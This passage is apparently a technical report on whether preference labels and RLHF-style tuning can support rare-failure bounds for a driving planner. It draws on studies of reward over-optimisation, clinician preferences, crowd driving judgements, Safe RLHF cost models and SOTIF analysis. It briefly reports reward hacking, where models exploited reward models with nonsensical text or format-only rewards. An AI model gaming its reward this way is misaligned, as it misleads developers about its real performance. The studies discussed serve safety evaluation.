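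A high-order penalty therefore gives much better evidence about rare failures than a KL penalty does. The developer would have to show that the tuned planner stays within the limit, which is difficult because the trajectories with the largest ratios may never appear in a sample.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model against one reward model and evaluating it with a stronger one on 128 held-out prompts. They deliberately made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the 8th power, a score twice as large becomes 256 times as large. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which the language model learned to exploit the reward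 model with nonsensical text, gave a similar contrast. Both experiments measured success by another reward model's score, not by a failure rate.

### Over-optimisation in images, movement and driving

Published measurements of over-optimisation come mainly from language models, but the problem also appears elsewhere. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer questions about charts, with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its earlier level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own.

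*EasyTune* (2026), a paper on software that generates human movement from text, gives an example closer to robotics. Asked for a person who lifts their right foot and sets it back down, an over-trained model might show the person lifting the foot continuously. The movement matches the words "lifts their right foot" but isn't realistic. A KL penalty and early stopping reduced the problem. The example is only an illustration and doesn't show how often such failures occur.

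In a driving experiment by Mbrice and colleagues, removing the human feedback improved the controller. The experiment doesn't isolate over-optimisation as the cause, because the two raters may have preferred the behaviour that the controller learned with their feedback.

Driving experiments also measure failures that are far more common than those in the developer's claim. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports crash rates from about 18% to 27% across its test environments. The reported spread of around 2 percentage points is 20,000 times the developer's limit. An experiment like this can detect large changes in how often a planner crashes in difficult tests, but not a rise from one to ten collisions per million.

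### Training on the worst cases

Ordinary preference training improves average results, so a system can get better overall while its worst results get worse. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) gives bad results more weight during training. One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction of the total. Another uses entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to worse results. In the main experiments, a bad result means that the model's answer does badly against a rival answer.

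The team trained language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with both preferences and ratings of harm, and compared their answers with those of eight other models. An answer won only if a language-model judge preferred it and an automatic harm model rated it safer. For each model, the team then averaged the win rate over the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training | Entropic risk, stronger setting | CVaR, worst 12.5% |
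|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Safety conflicts with helpfulness | 33.8% | 40.3% | 34.2% |
| Most severe harm | 57.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Less severe harm | 50.8% | 53.6% | 48.6% |

The stronger entropic setting did better on every type of prompt. Its 10-point gain on random prompts is encouraging, but the reported spreads of the two figures (12.3 and 9.5 points) are about as large. The CVaR version did slightly worse than ordinary training on both sets of harmful prompts. So risk-sensitive training can help with difficult cases, but not every version does.

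The worst 12.5% of 100 prompts is 12 or 13 prompts. A failure that occurs once per million prompts has a 0.01% chance of appearing anywhere in a set of 100, so the experiment provides almost no information about such failures. The measure is also a win rate, so a harmful answer can win if the answer it is compared with is worse.

Using the same measure for driving wouldn't solve the problem. If a serious collision counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the average over the worst 12.5% of scenarios is 0.000008 when there is one collision per million and 0.00008 when there are ten. A developer would need millions of scenarios to detect the difference, just as it would with an ordinary count of collisions.

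### When tuning makes failures rarer

Tuning on comparisons can also reduce failures, by the same formula. Suppose a planner collides in one of every hundred difficult scenarios, and the reward model scores collisions 9.2 points below its other trajectories. With $\beta = 1$, the best controller would collide in about one in a million of these scenarios. The KL divergence would be only about 0.01 nats, so a small divergence is compatible with either a large increase or a large decrease in the failure rate.

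Experiments support the claim that tuning can reduce collisions. Seneviratne and colleagues tuned a robot that then had far fewer collisions and interventions, and Shang and colleagues improved their planner's no-collision score with pairs derived from rules. Yang and colleagues note that the improvement may be limited if the paired trajectories don't involve a meaningful trade-off, such as between safety and comfort. A developer who wants fewer collisions therefore has good reason to collect pairs in which one trajectory is dangerous.

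The labels still don't show how much rarer the failures have become. If the reward model scored collisions 7 points below everything else instead of 9.2, the planner in the example would collide about nine times per million difficult scenarios instead of once. With either gap, the reward model ranks every collision last, which matches the choices of annotators who always reject collisions.

The developer therefore has to test the tuned planner itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that, for language models, the final system needs new human judgements, deliberately difficult prompts and safety tests even when its reward-model score is high.

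## Whether people's preferences track safety when both are measured

When people compare two options and also rate each one for safety, they usually prefer the one they rated safer. But a system can win most of its comparisons and still fail more often than its rivals, because most comparisons don't involve a failure. The most detailed measurements come from medicine. There is less evidence from driving, and it covers keeping a distance and staying in lane more than collisions.

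### What clinicians preferred and what they rated as harmful

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues at EPFL, 2026) analyses data from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians assess language models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The clinicians also gave absolute labels. They rated answers on several criteria from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) to +2 (strong), and the researchers counted −1 or −2 as a failure. The analysis concentrates on Harmlessness, which means avoiding dangerous recommendations, and Accuracy, which means agreeing with the facts and current guidelines. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The published table covers twelve of the models:

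| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
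| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, has the highest rate of Harmlessness failures, and the third most preferred, DeepSeek-Chat, has the lowest. The Bradley–Terry model predicts from the gap between their preference scores that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over DeepSeek-Chat 60% of the time.

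This can happen even if clinicians reject every harmful answer. A model whose answers fail in 18% of comparisons could lose all of those and still win 60% overall by winning 73% of the rest. If a planner fails once per million scenarios, annotators who rejected every failure would lower its win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

### Agreement within pairs

In 5,168 of the comparisons, about a fifth, the same clinician rated both answers, so the researchers could check the ratings against the choice.

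| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues call the last column the contradiction rate. They add ties to this rate to calculate a non-informativeness rate, which is 46.0% for Harmlessness and 39.0% for Accuracy. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion the clinician rated. These criteria could also include clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

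Most of the 46.0% consists of ties in the Harmlessness ratings, so the figure is less bad than it sounds. When the two ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer rated safer 93% of the time, which is good evidence that they usually favor the safer answer. The 93% may overstate the agreement, though, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything.

Two answers count as a tie whether both were rated +2 or both were rated −2, so an assessor would also want to know the ratings of the tied answers. The 4.0% includes pairs where clinicians preferred a +1 answer to a +2 answer, so it does not measure how often they chose a failing answer over an acceptable one.

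The team also tested what predicts a clinician's choice. They fitted one logistic regression using only the differences in Accuracy and Harmlessness ratings, and another using only what they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness). They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. The regression on safety ratings scored 0.551 and the one on surface features 0.588, which the paper converts into shares of 48.3% and 51.6%. Whether an answer refused or escalated the case made almost no difference.

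Those shares make the two influences look more separate than they are. The fit with all the features together was 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures, so safety ratings and surface features mostly predict the same choices. Completeness is also a doubtful surface feature, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. Length is more clearly a surface feature. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, yet 49.7% of ratings of long answers were Harmlessness failures, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Some of that gap may exist because harder cases need longer answers.

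To remedy this, the team reversed every vote in which the preferred answer had the lower Harmlessness or Accuracy rating, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. The order of the models changed, but the result is still only a ranking.

### Case mix and a correlation that doesn't match

The models weren't all tested on the same cases, because clinicians in different specialties chose models that suited their work. The five models tested on ECG images all have higher Accuracy failure rates than the other seven. Across all models, Harmlessness failures occurred in 24.4% of answers about ECGs and 1.4% of answers about reproductive health. A model with these failure rates would fail 12.9% of the time on an even mix of the two and 1.4% of the time on reproductive health alone. This problem affects the comparisons less, since both answers in a pair concern the same case. Elhassan and colleagues warn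 against reading their table as a ranking of which models are most dangerous.

The study's main correlation has a more serious problem, which is that it's unclear whether preferred models fail more or less. A figure plots preference against Harmlessness failures and gives a correlation of −0.61, with a rank correlation of −0.64. If the researchers used preference scores, preferred models fail less, which would undercut their argument. If they used rank positions, with 1 for the most preferred model, preferred models fail more. The caption mentions rank positions but doesn't specify which numbers the researchers used to calculate the correlation.

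Neither reading fits the table. Across the twelve listed models, the recalculated correlation between preference score and Harmlessness failures is −0.06, and the rank correlation is about +0.06. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference, because adding one model could not lower the rank correlation below about −0.26. The figure may be based on different ratings. The paper also gives Harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% for short case descriptions and 36.9% for long ones, both higher than any model's rate in the table.

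An assessor should therefore not rely on the −0.61. The table shows no relationship between preference and harm, but twelve models are too few to rule one out. If we treat them as a random sample of models, the true correlation could be from about −0.6 to 0.5.

These failures are also much more common than those a rare-failure claim is about. Even the best model in the table failed on Harmlessness in 5% of its ratings. General surgery had no failures, but with only 41 answers the true rate could still be about 7%. The study is good evidence that a preference ranking can diverge from a failure ranking, but it can't show how the two relate when failures occur once per million cases.

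### What people call reasonable driving

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared people's choices with driving rules. The team, most of whom worked at the driverless-car company Motional, created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five online workers watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the one that showed more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, and the team used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into one winner per pair.

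Separately, experts had ranked 14 rules by priority. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians came first and avoiding collisions with vehicles second, while speed limits and lane-keeping came last. Under this rulebook, the better of two drives is the one whose most serious violation is of the less important rule. If both drives break the same rule, the one with the milder violation is better.

The rulebook's safety-first ordering matched the crowd's choice in 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. The median annotator matched the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time, so people's choices agreed with the safety-first ordering almost as often as they agreed with one another.

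That is weak evidence about collisions, which appeared in only about 14% of the pairs. Even if people had preferred the wrong drive in all of those pairs, overall agreement could have been as high as 86%. The videos also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

A model's high average agreement with people can hide a failure on a safety-critical pair. When 34 annotators compared a drive in which the car hit a pedestrian with one in which it hit a vehicle, 29 made the safer choice and preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. Helou and colleagues then trained several models on the crowd's choices, and two of them preferred the drive that hit the pedestrian, even though they had matched the crowd on 79.1% and 82.3% of pairs overall.

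People also disagreed with the rulebook in cases where they may have been right. In one pair, one car passed a pedestrian at low speed, while the other kept more distance but drove much faster. Of 34 annotators, 33 preferred the slower car. The researchers took this as a sign that the rule gave too little weight to speed.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a new rulebook on the same choices and reached 80.9% agreement. Their standard version scores a drive by the moment when the car comes closest to another vehicle. When they instead added up all the moments at which the car was too close, agreement fell to 70.8%. So how closely preferences track safety depends partly on how researchers measure safety.

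In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard rulebook favours changing lanes to keep a distance, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians, not the car, having closed the gap. Annotators might also have thought that an abrupt swerve was more dangerous. A comparison label doesn't record which reason they had, but an assessor would need to know, because only the concern about swerving is a judgement about risk.

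Both studies used the same annotators, who were asked about reasonable driving. People's preferences could be less closely linked to safety if a developer instead asks which ride they would enjoy more.

### The case for recovering shared safety concerns

People want different things from a car, but almost everyone wants it not to crash. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, argue that this shared concern can be recovered from the comparisons of people who otherwise disagree. They assume that each person's reward for an action has two parts:

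$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $z$ the type of person. The first part covers individual tastes. The second is a penalty that is the same for everyone, $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 for any other.

Their first theorem requires a large penalty, $K > 2L \max|r_{\text{user}}|$, where $L$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. Suppose a three-second trajectory has 30 steps, and taste adds between −1 and 1 at each step. Taste can give an unsafe trajectory at most 60 points more than a safe one. If the penalty for a single unsafe action is more than 60, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one.

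The theorem then shows that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons also scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. With that much data, a Bradley–Terry model ranks trajectories by their win rate against the others, averaged over all the people. For every person, a safe trajectory wins at least as often as an unsafe one and wins their direct comparison, so its average is higher.

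This is an argument for comparison labels, because annotators don't need to agree about comfort or speed, or explain what they consider unsafe. But it assumes, as the benchmark bound does, that people never prefer a failure to a non-failure. The penalty is also the same for every unsafe action, so the theorem doesn't determine the choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. Like any ranking of trajectories, the result also doesn't determine the failure rate.

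The second theorem shows that if one type of person supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the reward model's ordering matches that type's ordering exactly. The threshold depends on how far apart the disputed trajectories are in that type's ranking. With 100 trajectories, and at least 20 others between the two members of every disputed pair, a share above 82.5% is enough. The model still ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it also learns the majority's tastes, which can cause problems when a developer reuses it for a different task.

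Lin and Brown therefore avoid adding the learned reward to the new task's reward. They group the comparisons by inferred type of person and learn a set of behaviours from each group's preferences. A second controller then chooses among these behaviours to do the new task. If each behaviour is safe, a combination of them should be too. Their bound on violations grows as the learned behaviours fall further short of the best possible ones.

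They tested two versions of this method in six simulated environments, with tasks such as running while avoiding forbidden areas or staying under a speed limit. On average, the versions had 2% and 3% of the safety violations of a controller trained only on the task. They earned 92% and 93% of the task reward of a controller that knew the true safety rule. The weakest result was on the Reach task, where one version had 17% of the task-only controller's violations. They also ran a small language-model-style test with one query and two types of user, in which the method eliminated harmful choices but lost some task reward.

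The researchers generated the labels in these experiments from reward functions that already contained the shared safety penalty, rather than collecting them from people. The results therefore show that the method can recover such a penalty when it exists, but not that people's choices contain one.

Lin and Brown acknowledge that a real crowd may not agree on what is safe. When they flipped some labels at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed. A developer who monitored only task performance could therefore miss the decline in safety.

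### Rating a sample of pairs for failure

An assessor can test the premise on the developer's own data by having other people rate a sample of the labelled pairs. These raters judge each trajectory separately against the definition of failure in the claim. They shouldn't know which trajectory won, because that could influence their ratings. The assessor then counts four outcomes, shown here with invented figures for 2,000 pairs:

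| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither trajectory failed | 1,880 |
| Only the rejected trajectory failed | 94 |
| Only the preferred trajectory failed | 6 |
| Both trajectories failed | 20 |

Annotators preferred the less safe option in 0.3% of all pairs, but they could make that mistake only in the 100 pairs where exactly one trajectory failed. Excluding the other pairs raises the error rate to 6%, though with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. The same correction raises the Harmlessness contradiction rate in the MOOVE study from 4.0% to 6.9%. In another 20 pairs both trajectories failed, so training on them raises the score of a failing trajectory whichever one the annotator picked.

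If serious collisions are as rare as the developer claims, a random sample of 2,000 pairs will almost certainly contain none. The assessor can add pairs in which a simulator or sensor log records a collision, and report them separately. Counting near misses as failures would also provide more cases, but the assessor would then be measuring how people judge near misses.

Someone should also watch each of the six pairs in which the preferred trajectory failed. If the clip ended before the impact, the developer can show annotators longer clips. If annotators saw the collision and still preferred that trajectory, the developer needs to find out why before training on more of their labels.

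## Adding absolute safety labels to comparisons

A preference scale built only from comparisons has no zero point. Developers can add one by asking annotators to also label each behaviour as safe or unsafe. These labels can help train a safer controller, but they don't bound its failure rate. To bound it, developers need absolute labels on a random sample of the finished controller's behaviour that they didn't use in training.

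### How Safe RLHF sets the zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected both absolute safety labels and comparisons for a language model's answers. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

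The team fitted an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness comparisons. It used the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels to fit a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. If annotators judge answer A more harmful than answer B, the loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(A) - C(B)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_A\, C(A)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_B\, C(B)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are also Bradley–Terry losses, but they compare each answer with an imagined answer whose cost is 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe. An "unsafe" label counts as a judgement that the answer is more harmful than the imagined one.

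The same loss would work for driving. Suppose that in one of the developer's pairs, trajectory A hits a cyclist and trajectory B stops in time, and the cost model gives them costs of 1.5 and −0.5. The comparison term is 0.13 and the two label terms are 0.20 and 0.47, for a total loss of 0.80. If both costs rise by 3, their difference is still 2, so the comparison term doesn't change. But B now has a cost of 2.5 despite its "safe" label, which raises the total loss to 2.72, so training pushes the costs back down.

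Because annotators label each answer separately, the data also record failures that Rho and Lee's outside option would miss.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's evaluation prompts. The final rate is still 24,500 harmful answers per million. Because these are absolute labels, they are direct evidence about failures on those prompts. But many of the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

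The comparisons were still useful for training. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. One likely reason is that comparisons show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so the model can improve before it produces any safe ones. Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

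The learned zero point is only approximate. The cost models put between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero. The team also wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but found this hard to guarantee, so training limited only the average cost. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in a hundred is extremely harmful.

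### Whether comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this cost model has a structural flaw. If annotators compare every pair among $K$ answers to a prompt, they produce $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels. As $K$ grows, the comparisons could outweigh the labels, and the model could assign a positive cost to an answer that annotators labelled safe.

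Their example has two safe answers. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. The second is slightly more harmful, and its cost $c$ is unknown. The example assumes that all $N = K(K-1)/2$ comparisons rank the second answer as more harmful than the first, and that $K$ labels say the second answer is safe. The part of the loss that depends on $c$ is then

$$L(c) = -N \log \sigma(c + 0.9) - K \log \sigma(-c)$$

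The comparisons push $c$ up and the labels push it down. They balance where

$$\sigma(c) = \frac{N}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c + 0.9}}$$

Solving this for different numbers of answers gives the following costs:

| Answers | Comparisons per safety label | Cost of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 1.47 |

With five answers per prompt, the cost is positive, so the model classifies a safe answer as unsafe. Five is a realistic number because Dai and colleagues collected three to six.

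Multiplying the safety term by $(K-1)/2$ removes the problem in this example. The two terms then have equal weight, and the cost is −0.45 for any number of answers. As long as the first answer's cost is negative and the comparisons don't outweigh the labels, the second answer's cost is also negative.

The loss in *Safe RLHF* already weights safety labels this way. It includes a safety term for each answer in every pair, so the label of an answer that appears in ten comparisons counts ten times. Under that loss, the second answer in the example would get a cost of −0.45. The objection applies only to a pipeline that counts each label once.

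The example also makes two unrealistic assumptions. It applies all ten comparisons to the same two answers, although ten comparisons among five answers would normally cover each pair once. It also fixes the first answer's cost at −0.9, while real training could lower that cost instead of raising the second answer's. Costs of −3 and −1, for example, are consistent with both the comparison and the labels.

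A second example in the paper mistakenly puts the safe answer where the formula expects the more harmful one. The example correctly gives the safe answer a lower cost (−0.92) than the unsafe answer (2.61), but reports a large loss of 12.2. With the answers in the right places, the loss is only about 0.44.

A neural network can still make the error that Pandit and colleagues describe, because it can't adjust the score of each answer separately. They tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 answers from that project's own test data. It marked all 534 unsafe answers as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore 58%, far below the figures that Dai and colleagues reported. A different version of the model or a different cut-off might explain the gap.

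Reweighting would not fix every cause of such errors. In one case, the cost model scored a refusal as unsafe because it called the request "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to individual words. A driving model could make a similar mistake by treating all hard braking as unsafe, even when it prevents a collision.

### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

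Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It gives each answer a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They then train the language model to maximise

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C,\, 0)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward for helpfulness, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average classifier score exceeds a limit $d$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

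By their theorem, the best solution has an average classifier score of at most $d + \epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. (If the average reward of the best model within the limit might be negative, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.) If the largest reward is 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 takes a $\lambda$ of 1,000. The team instead chose a moderate fixed value by experiment. In one test, a $\lambda$ of 30 made every answer score as safe, but many answers became less helpful. With that $\lambda$ and a largest reward of 10, the theorem would allow the average score to exceed the limit by up to 0.33, a third of the whole scale.

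This result doesn't limit how often the model fails. The paper partly acknowledges this, noting that the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". Suppose the limit on the average score is 0.1, and 99% of answers score 0.05 while 1% are clearly unsafe and score 0.9. The average is about 0.06, so the model meets the limit even though it gives 10,000 unsafe answers per million.

A much lower average would limit the number of high scores. Since no score is below 0, the share of answers that score 0.5 or more can't exceed twice the average. To guarantee fewer than one such answer per million, the developer would need an average score below 0.0000005. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't cover unsafe answers that the classifier scores below 0.5.

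The paper reports that the classifier agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time, but this figure covers only answers that the classifier passed as safe. Human experts agreed that 714 of 786 such answers from the Safe RLHF model were safe, as were 842 of 898 from the new model, or 92.4% overall. They judged the other 56 of the new model's passed answers unsafe, so the new model gave at least 56 unsafe answers to 1,000 test prompts, or at least 56,000 per million. The test data included prompts designed to get around safety training, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. A low average score would not have revealed these 56 answers, because the classifier had scored them all as safe.

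In another test, the team trained the classifier on Safe RLHF's data, and it missed 8 of 534 unsafe answers (1.5%). A developer can't assume this rate will stay the same after tuning, because tuning favours any unsafe answers that the classifier wrongly passes.

Human evaluations give good evidence that the method makes a model safer on the team's own prompts. Evaluators judged 64.0% of answers safe with the original Safe RLHF method, 75.3% when the team changed only the cost model, using a new classifier, and 93.6% when it also changed the training objective. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found that a classifier worked less well than a cost model fitted to both comparisons and labels. The two teams used different data, so it isn't clear which signal is better for training. An assessor would learn more about failures from the human verdicts than from the theorem.

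### Safety labels for a robot controller

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) combines preference comparisons with safety labels to tune a four-legged robot. Its method, SA-LineCoSpar, adjusts four settings of a filter that changes the robot's commands to keep it away from obstacles. A person watches the robot try several combinations of settings, says which run performed better, and labels each run safe or unsafe.

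The method uses both answers to estimate a single score $r$ for each combination of settings. The comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model, and the safety labels follow

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta - r}{c_o}\right)$$

where $c_o$ represents noise in the labels and $\beta$ is the boundary between unsafe and safe. The team set $\beta$ to 0 in advance. The method then tries only combinations whose estimated score is more than half a standard deviation above the boundary. A combination with an estimate of 0.3 qualifies if the standard deviation is 0.4, but not if it is 0.8.

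The team ran 30 rounds in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, with three combinations in each round. The robot learned to walk between obstacles with only minor safety violations in simulation, while a setting based on worst-case assumptions was safe but failed to make progress. In a separate simulation with artificial preferences, the safety labels reduced the number of unsafe combinations tried and barely affected how well the method found the best one.

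The labels describe runs the robot actually carried out, an advantage over labels for imagined paths. But Cosner and colleagues designed the method to avoid unsafe settings, not to rule them out, and the 120 runs tested many different settings. Even 120 independent runs of the final setting without a failure would only show that its failure rate is below about 2.5%.

### Justifications and reasons

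Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, introduce a method called DROPJ, which asks up to three questions about a pair of driving clips. Is the first clip safe? Is the second? If both are safe, which one is better? The method converts the answers into a single training label, which is the target probability that the first clip wins:

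| Annotator's answers | Training label |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both are unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

A label of 0.75 trains the reward model toward a score difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A label of 1 pushes the difference as high as possible, so safety has more influence than style. However, two unsafe clips get the same label as two equally good safe ones, so the conversion loses the annotator's absolute judgment of whether the clips were safe. A developer who uses this method should store the original answers.

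The team tested DROPJ in a simulated car-racing game. A user drove for about five minutes in a learned simulation of the game, then someone answered 500 questions about pairs of clips from that driving. Adding the safety questions increased the time per comparison only from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds.

With the extra weight on safety, the car spent almost no time on the grass, compared with 6.3% of steps when safety and style had equal weight. Its average game score fell from 2,423 to 2,097. These are averages over only ten drives. In a harder version with other cars and potholes, giving collisions with cars slightly less weight also led the car to hit more potholes, because those collisions pushed it into the potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore advise care in setting the weights when one hazard can lead to another.

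In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to choose the better of two trajectories and tick the reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons. They collected 350 comparisons in a simulation of off-road navigation, in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

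Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5% in four test scenes. This comparison shows the effect of human feedback as a whole, so a developer can't tell from it how much the reasons contributed.

The reasons annotators tick are also not safety labels. If an annotator ticks "safe clearance" for the winner, the loser may have hit an obstacle or only passed a little closer to it. A developer could use these reasons in the benchmark bound only by adding "caused a collision" as a reason for rejecting the loser.

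### Choosing labels for training and for a bound

The right labels depend on what the developer wants to do with them:

| Purpose | Labels to collect |
|---|---|
| Choosing between acceptable driving styles | Comparisons |
| Training the planner to avoid failures | Comparisons, plus a safe/unsafe label for each trajectory |
| Finding out why one trajectory lost | Comparisons with reasons |
| Bounding the failure rate | Failure labels for a random sample of the released planner's driving |

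To support a bound, annotators have to label failures using the same definition as the claim. A general "unsafe" label is too broad. In the racing game it covered driving on grass, and in *Safe RLHF* it covered everything from offensive language to terrorism. If the developer's annotators mark 400 trajectories as unsafe, the assessor doesn't know how many involve a serious collision.

The sample also has to represent real use, so holding back part of a training collection full of difficult cases isn't enough. Pandit and colleagues tested on held-back examples, but these came from the same collection of normal and deliberately difficult prompts as the training data.

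Calculating the bound from training data can hide failures completely. Suppose the planner causes five serious collisions per million scenarios, and the developer finds 15 in a random sample of 3 million. Engineers retrain the planner until it handles those 15 scenarios, then replay the whole sample in a simulator and find no collisions. The 3/n rule appears to give a bound of one per million. But if the planner has learned to handle only those 15 scenarios, its real failure rate is still about five per million. A new sample of 3 million would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of containing no collisions.

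The developer should therefore reserve the sample for the bound before anyone sees the results. If it comes from recorded drives, the developer should set aside whole drives, because clips from one drive aren't independent. Engineers shouldn't use the sample to choose a cut-off for the cost model or decide when to stop training. If they use even one of its failures to improve the planner, they can move the sample into the training data, but they need a new sample to test the next version. An assessor should ask when the developer drew the sample and who has had access to it since.

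## How scenario-based testing and SOTIF analysis assess rare failures

Scenario-based testing and SOTIF analysis can find rare failures much sooner than random driving does. They support an upper limit on the failure rate only if the developer also knows how often each kind of scenario occurs, has tested every kind, and can show that its simulator matches real driving. Comparison labels can help with several steps of the analysis, but not with estimating the remaining risk.

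### Specifying the function and finding its hazards

ISO 21448 sets out the steps of a SOTIF analysis in a fixed order. Betschinske and colleagues follow that order using the standard's example of a car that brakes needlessly. The developer's planner could also brake needlessly, for instance if it treated the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle.

The developer first specifies what the function does and the conditions it is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). The planner's ODD might be main roads and city streets, by day and night, at up to 110 km/h and without snow. An ODD doesn't include how often its conditions occur, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so it can't replace the operational distribution.

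Next, engineers list behaviours that could cause harm. Needless braking, for example, could cause a rear-end collision or make a passenger fall. They can drop a behaviour from the list only if every resulting hazard is harmless or generally controllable. A driver following closely can't always avoid a car that stops without warning, so needless braking stays on the list. This step also has to cover conditions outside the ODD, because the car may end up in snow even if its ODD excludes it.

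The engineers then look for weaknesses that could produce the behaviour and for the triggering conditions that would expose them. For needless braking, the weakness might be a camera system that mistakes dark, sharp-edged shapes for objects, and the triggering condition might be low sun behind a bridge. If the risk is too high, they change the system, perhaps by checking the camera against radar, and start again from the specification. Preference tuning also changes the system, so an assessor should ask whether the developer repeated the hazard analysis afterwards.

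### Setting a limit and a validation target

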